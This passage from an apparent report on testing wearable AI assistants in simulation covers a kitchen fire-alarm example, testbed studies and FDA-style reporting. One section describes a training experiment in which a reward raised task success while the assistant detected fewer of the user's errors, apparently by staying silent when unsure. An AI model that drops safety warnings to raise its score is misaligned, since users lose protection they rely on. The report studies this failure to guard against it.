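The town hall also covered which changes call for new evidence from users. A company that improves a program for detecting lesions, without changing how people use it, needs to submit only a short justification and summary. A company that replaces an infusion pump's monochrome display with a touchscreen needs to submit a new study with users. These categories determine what companies submit, while FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) covers the design process.

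Retuning the kitchen alarm changes how often the cook hears it, which can change whether she believes it. A developer who argues by analogy that retuning needs no new sessions with people, because the alarm's words are the same, would miss this effect.

### Three remedies for a needless call

The developer could raise the threshold at which the assistant calls for help, have it ask the cook first, or add a heat sensor near the stove. The table compares these remedies for one day with 100,000 wearers. It keeps the earlier assumptions that there are 100 emergencies, that the assistant detects 95 per cent of them, and that it raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the other wearer-days. The effects of each remedy are also invented, and a real tester would have to measure them.

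| Remedy | Assumed effect | Emergencies missed | False calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 | 999 |
| Higher threshold | Detection falls to 85%, false alarms to 0.2% | 15 | 200 |
| Confirmation question | Cooks cancel 90% of false alarms and, by mistake, 2% of real ones | 7 | 100 |
| Heat sensor has to agree with the camera | The sensor confirms 96% of real alarms and 5% of false ones | 9 | 50 |
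| Heat sensor can also raise the alarm alone | The sensor catches three of the five missed emergencies and adds false alarms on 0.5% of quiet days | 2 | about 1,490 |

A higher threshold gives the assistant no new information, so it reduces false alarms by ignoring weaker evidence, some of which comes from real fires. Choi and colleagues saw this trade-off when they told image models to report only clear and immediate danger. In the table, the higher threshold prevents about 80 false calls for each extra emergency missed, while the confirmation question prevents about 470.

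Asking the cook first spares the fire brigade the 999 false alarms, but the cooks still get them all. Asking also takes time. In *Sensible Agent*, exchanges in which people confirmed the assistant's suggestions took 28.5 seconds on average, compared with 16.4 seconds when they asked a voice assistant for something. Those were everyday requests from ten people, so the extra 12 seconds are only a rough guide to the delay in an emergency. The kitchen assistant could avoid some of the harm by warning the cook at once and delaying only the outgoing call.

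The developer also has to decide whether the assistant should go ahead with the call if the cook does not answer its question. Going ahead could send the fire brigade to a cook who did not hear the question over the extractor fan. But a design that cancels the call would be hard to defend, because an unconscious cook would get no help and could die.

The heat sensor is the only one of the three that adds information about the pan, and its effect depends on the rule for combining it with the camera. Requiring both to agree reduces false calls but misses more fires, while letting either raise the alarm does the reverse. A model that weighed the two together might reduce both kinds of error. However, a searing pan is also very hot, and testing whether a physical sensor could distinguish it from burning oil requires a real pan, because the simulator supplies the temperature in the virtual kitchen.

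### Checking the repair

The matched control for the steak scene has the same cook, pan and smoke, but the oil catches fire. A higher threshold might prevent the necessary call as well as the needless one, so the tester runs both scenes several times. New versions with a different pan, lamp or cut of meat help show whether the fix works beyond the original scene.

For the field trial, 20 cooks might wear the glasses at home for two weeks, with their ordinary smoke alarms left on and the assistant's calls sent to a supervisor instead of the fire brigade. If the assistant still made false calls on 1 per cent of days, as before, 280 days of wear would have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one. A trial with no false calls could not establish that the rate had fallen, because the upper limit on the rate would be about 1.1 per cent, assuming that the days are independent. Asking the cooks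 to sear meat every few days would make better use of the time. The developer would learn almost nothing about missed fires from the trial, and has to rely instead on the control scene and on recordings of fires staged by professionals.

### What developers have done with their findings

Many papers present a testbed as a way to improve a product, which is a weaker claim than reporting an improvement. *SIMMC* (Crook, Poddar and colleagues, 2019), which describes a Facebook platform, is an early example. The platform paired crowd workers, one as the user and one as the assistant, in 3D scenes for tasks such as buying furniture. An AI agent could also play the assistant. The workers saw the scenes in a web browser, not a headset.

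The platform logged the dialogue, the users' actions and the layout of objects, and took a screenshot whenever somebody sent a message. These records contain much of what a developer needs to reproduce a bad reply. They are less useful when the assistant wrongly stays silent, because the platform took no screenshot without a message. Crook and colleagues planned to release the dialogues to other researchers, and they report no change to an assistant as a result.

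Google's *Sensible Agent* changed in response to simulated situations, but this happened before the headset trial. Forty people looked at synthetic pictures and descriptions of everyday scenes in a web browser and wrote what they would want an assistant to do. Of their 960 answers, 937 asked for some help. They often preferred a yes-or-no question in scenes where they would be in a hurry, and more often wanted several options in scenes set in unfamiliar places. The researchers used these patterns to write the examples that guide the assistant's language model.

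In the trial with ten people that followed, five said that selecting by gaze sometimes interfered with reading, and some looked away from the panel to avoid choosing something by accident. The prototype estimated gaze from the direction of the head and selected an option after 3.5 seconds, so the equipment may explain part of the problem. Three people wanted a sign that the system had registered their answer. The paper proposes that future versions combine several kinds of input and remember users' preferences, but it does not describe a revised version. Google's article on *Sensible Agent* also calls it a research prototype and lists future directions.

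Ricci, Boldini and colleagues at New York University tested a belt that vibrates to warn visually impaired people of obstacles (*Virtual reality as a means to explore assistive technologies*, 2023). Forty-eight healthy people crossed a virtual park while the headset simulated one of three eye diseases. The belt reduced crossing times and the total number of collisions. With simulated macular degeneration, which blocks central vision, the median crossing time fell from about 150 seconds to 100.

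The simulator sent the obstacles' positions to the belt, so the trial tested the vibrations and not the camera that would normally detect obstacles. Collisions had no consequences, and participants may have put speed first. Ricci and colleagues removed outliers from the analysis and attribute them to participants who hurried, ignored the vibrations and hit many obstacles. These sessions may be the most useful to a developer, because they show how the belt could fail with a real user.

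Ricci and colleagues say such results can help refine aids, but they mostly propose improvements to the test, such as rewarding people for avoiding obstacles. They report no change to the belt. Members of the team continued this work in *Navigation Training for Persons With Visual Disability Through Multisensory Assistive Technology* (Ricci, Liguori and colleagues, 2024).

Apple's update to its crash detection is a documented change to a product on sale, but it followed false calls by customers' devices, not findings from a testbed. These few cases are weak evidence of how often manufacturers of glasses, cars or robots fix faults they find in simulation, because a company can fix a fault without publishing anything.

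### When training raises the score and misses more errors

A developer can also use the testbed to train the assistant. Zheng and colleagues tried this in their simulated kitchen with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Their method, GRPO, has the model attempt each scenario several times and then makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. They used 120 scenarios for training and 30 others for checking progress, and updated the model 12 times. Each attempt earned a reward:

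reward = success + 0.30 × prevention − 0.02 × false flags − 0.05 × turns / 200

Success is 1 if the cook finishes in time and 0 otherwise. Prevention is 1 if the assistant stops the planned mistake. A false flag is a report of a mistake the cook has not made, and the formula counts at most 15 of them. The penalty for conversation turns stops rising at 200 turns.

The team ran the 30 checking scenarios three times before and after training, with two different models playing the cook.

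| Model playing the cook | Finished in time | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 33.3% → 42.2% | 49.0% → 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% → 67.8% | 43.0% → 28.7% |

With the first cook, the trained assistant completed 38 of 90 runs, up from 30 before training, but detected a smaller share of her mistakes. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the reward made it stop reporting errors it was unsure about. False flags did fall, from 517 to 391 in the 90 runs with the second cook.

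The penalty for false flags seems too small to explain the whole drop. The formula adds 0.30 for preventing the mistake and subtracts 0.02 for a false flag, so reporting a suspected mistake raises the expected score whenever the chance of preventing it is above about 6 per cent. The larger problem may be that the formula gives nothing for detecting a mistake too late to prevent it, and more than three times as much for finishing in time as for prevention. A cook can often make a mistake, correct it herself and still finish within the time limit.

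Chance may also have contributed. Before training, the detection rate with the first cook had a standard deviation of 11.9 percentage points across the three passes. The two evaluations also used different definitions of detection, though the rate fell in both.

The gain in success is also uncertain, because the 30 checking scenarios shared recipes and kitchen layouts with the training set and the team kept no separate test set for cooking. In a similar experiment with phone settings, which did have a separate test set, success fell from 27.8 to 25.6 per cent with one type of simulated user and rose from 3.3 to 4.4 per cent with another. Zheng and colleagues do not consider this a reliable improvement.

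In the invented kitchen, an assistant trained this way might help the user finish cooking dinner more often but mention the tea towel less often. A developer can guard against this by setting a minimum detection rate for dangerous errors and rejecting any update that falls below it, however much the total score improves. The steak scene and its control should also stay out of the training set, because an assistant trained on them may pass only because it has learned those two scenes.

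### What a test report should disclose

For devices that need new user testing, the FDA expects a report with the risk analysis, the critical tasks, a summary of earlier evaluations and details of validation testing on the final design. Testing the final design matters for AI assistants because developers often fix faults between rounds of testing, so the earlier results come from earlier versions.

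A report on the kitchen assistant would need to cover at least the following:

| What to disclose | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, instructions, app and glasses | The company releases a version that nobody tested |
| Which parts of the assistant, its sensors and the user were real | Readers credit the software with a hidden researcher's decisions |
| Scenarios, correct behaviour, and any scenes used in training | A high score reflects easy or familiar scenes |
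| Participants, early exits and excluded data | The people who ignored the warnings disappear from the results |
| Who or what judged the runs, and how often people disagreed with the verdicts | A biased judge makes one version look better |
| False and missed alarms separately, with counts and upper limits | A good average hides missed fires |
| Delay, network conditions, battery use and behaviour when a part fails | The glasses work only on the laboratory's connection |
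| Each serious failure, its cause, the remedy and the results for both matched scenes | A repair for false alarms causes missed ones |
| Known faults that remain, and conditions nobody tested | The company mistakes a lack of evidence for safety |

*From Seeing to Acting* supplies most of the row on delay and networks. It also warns against treating marketing specifications as evidence that glasses will work all day, and recommends that wearers keep diaries over a longer period.

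The company should set a separate release limit for each critical task before it sees the results. Zheng and colleagues caution that a good score in their simulators is not evidence that an assistant is safe in the real world, so the report also needs results from the physical kitchen and the field trial. If the evidence on false calls is still limited, the company could release only the recipe help and the spoken fire warnings, tell buyers plainly that the glasses do not call for help, and leave outgoing calls switched off until further trials support them.
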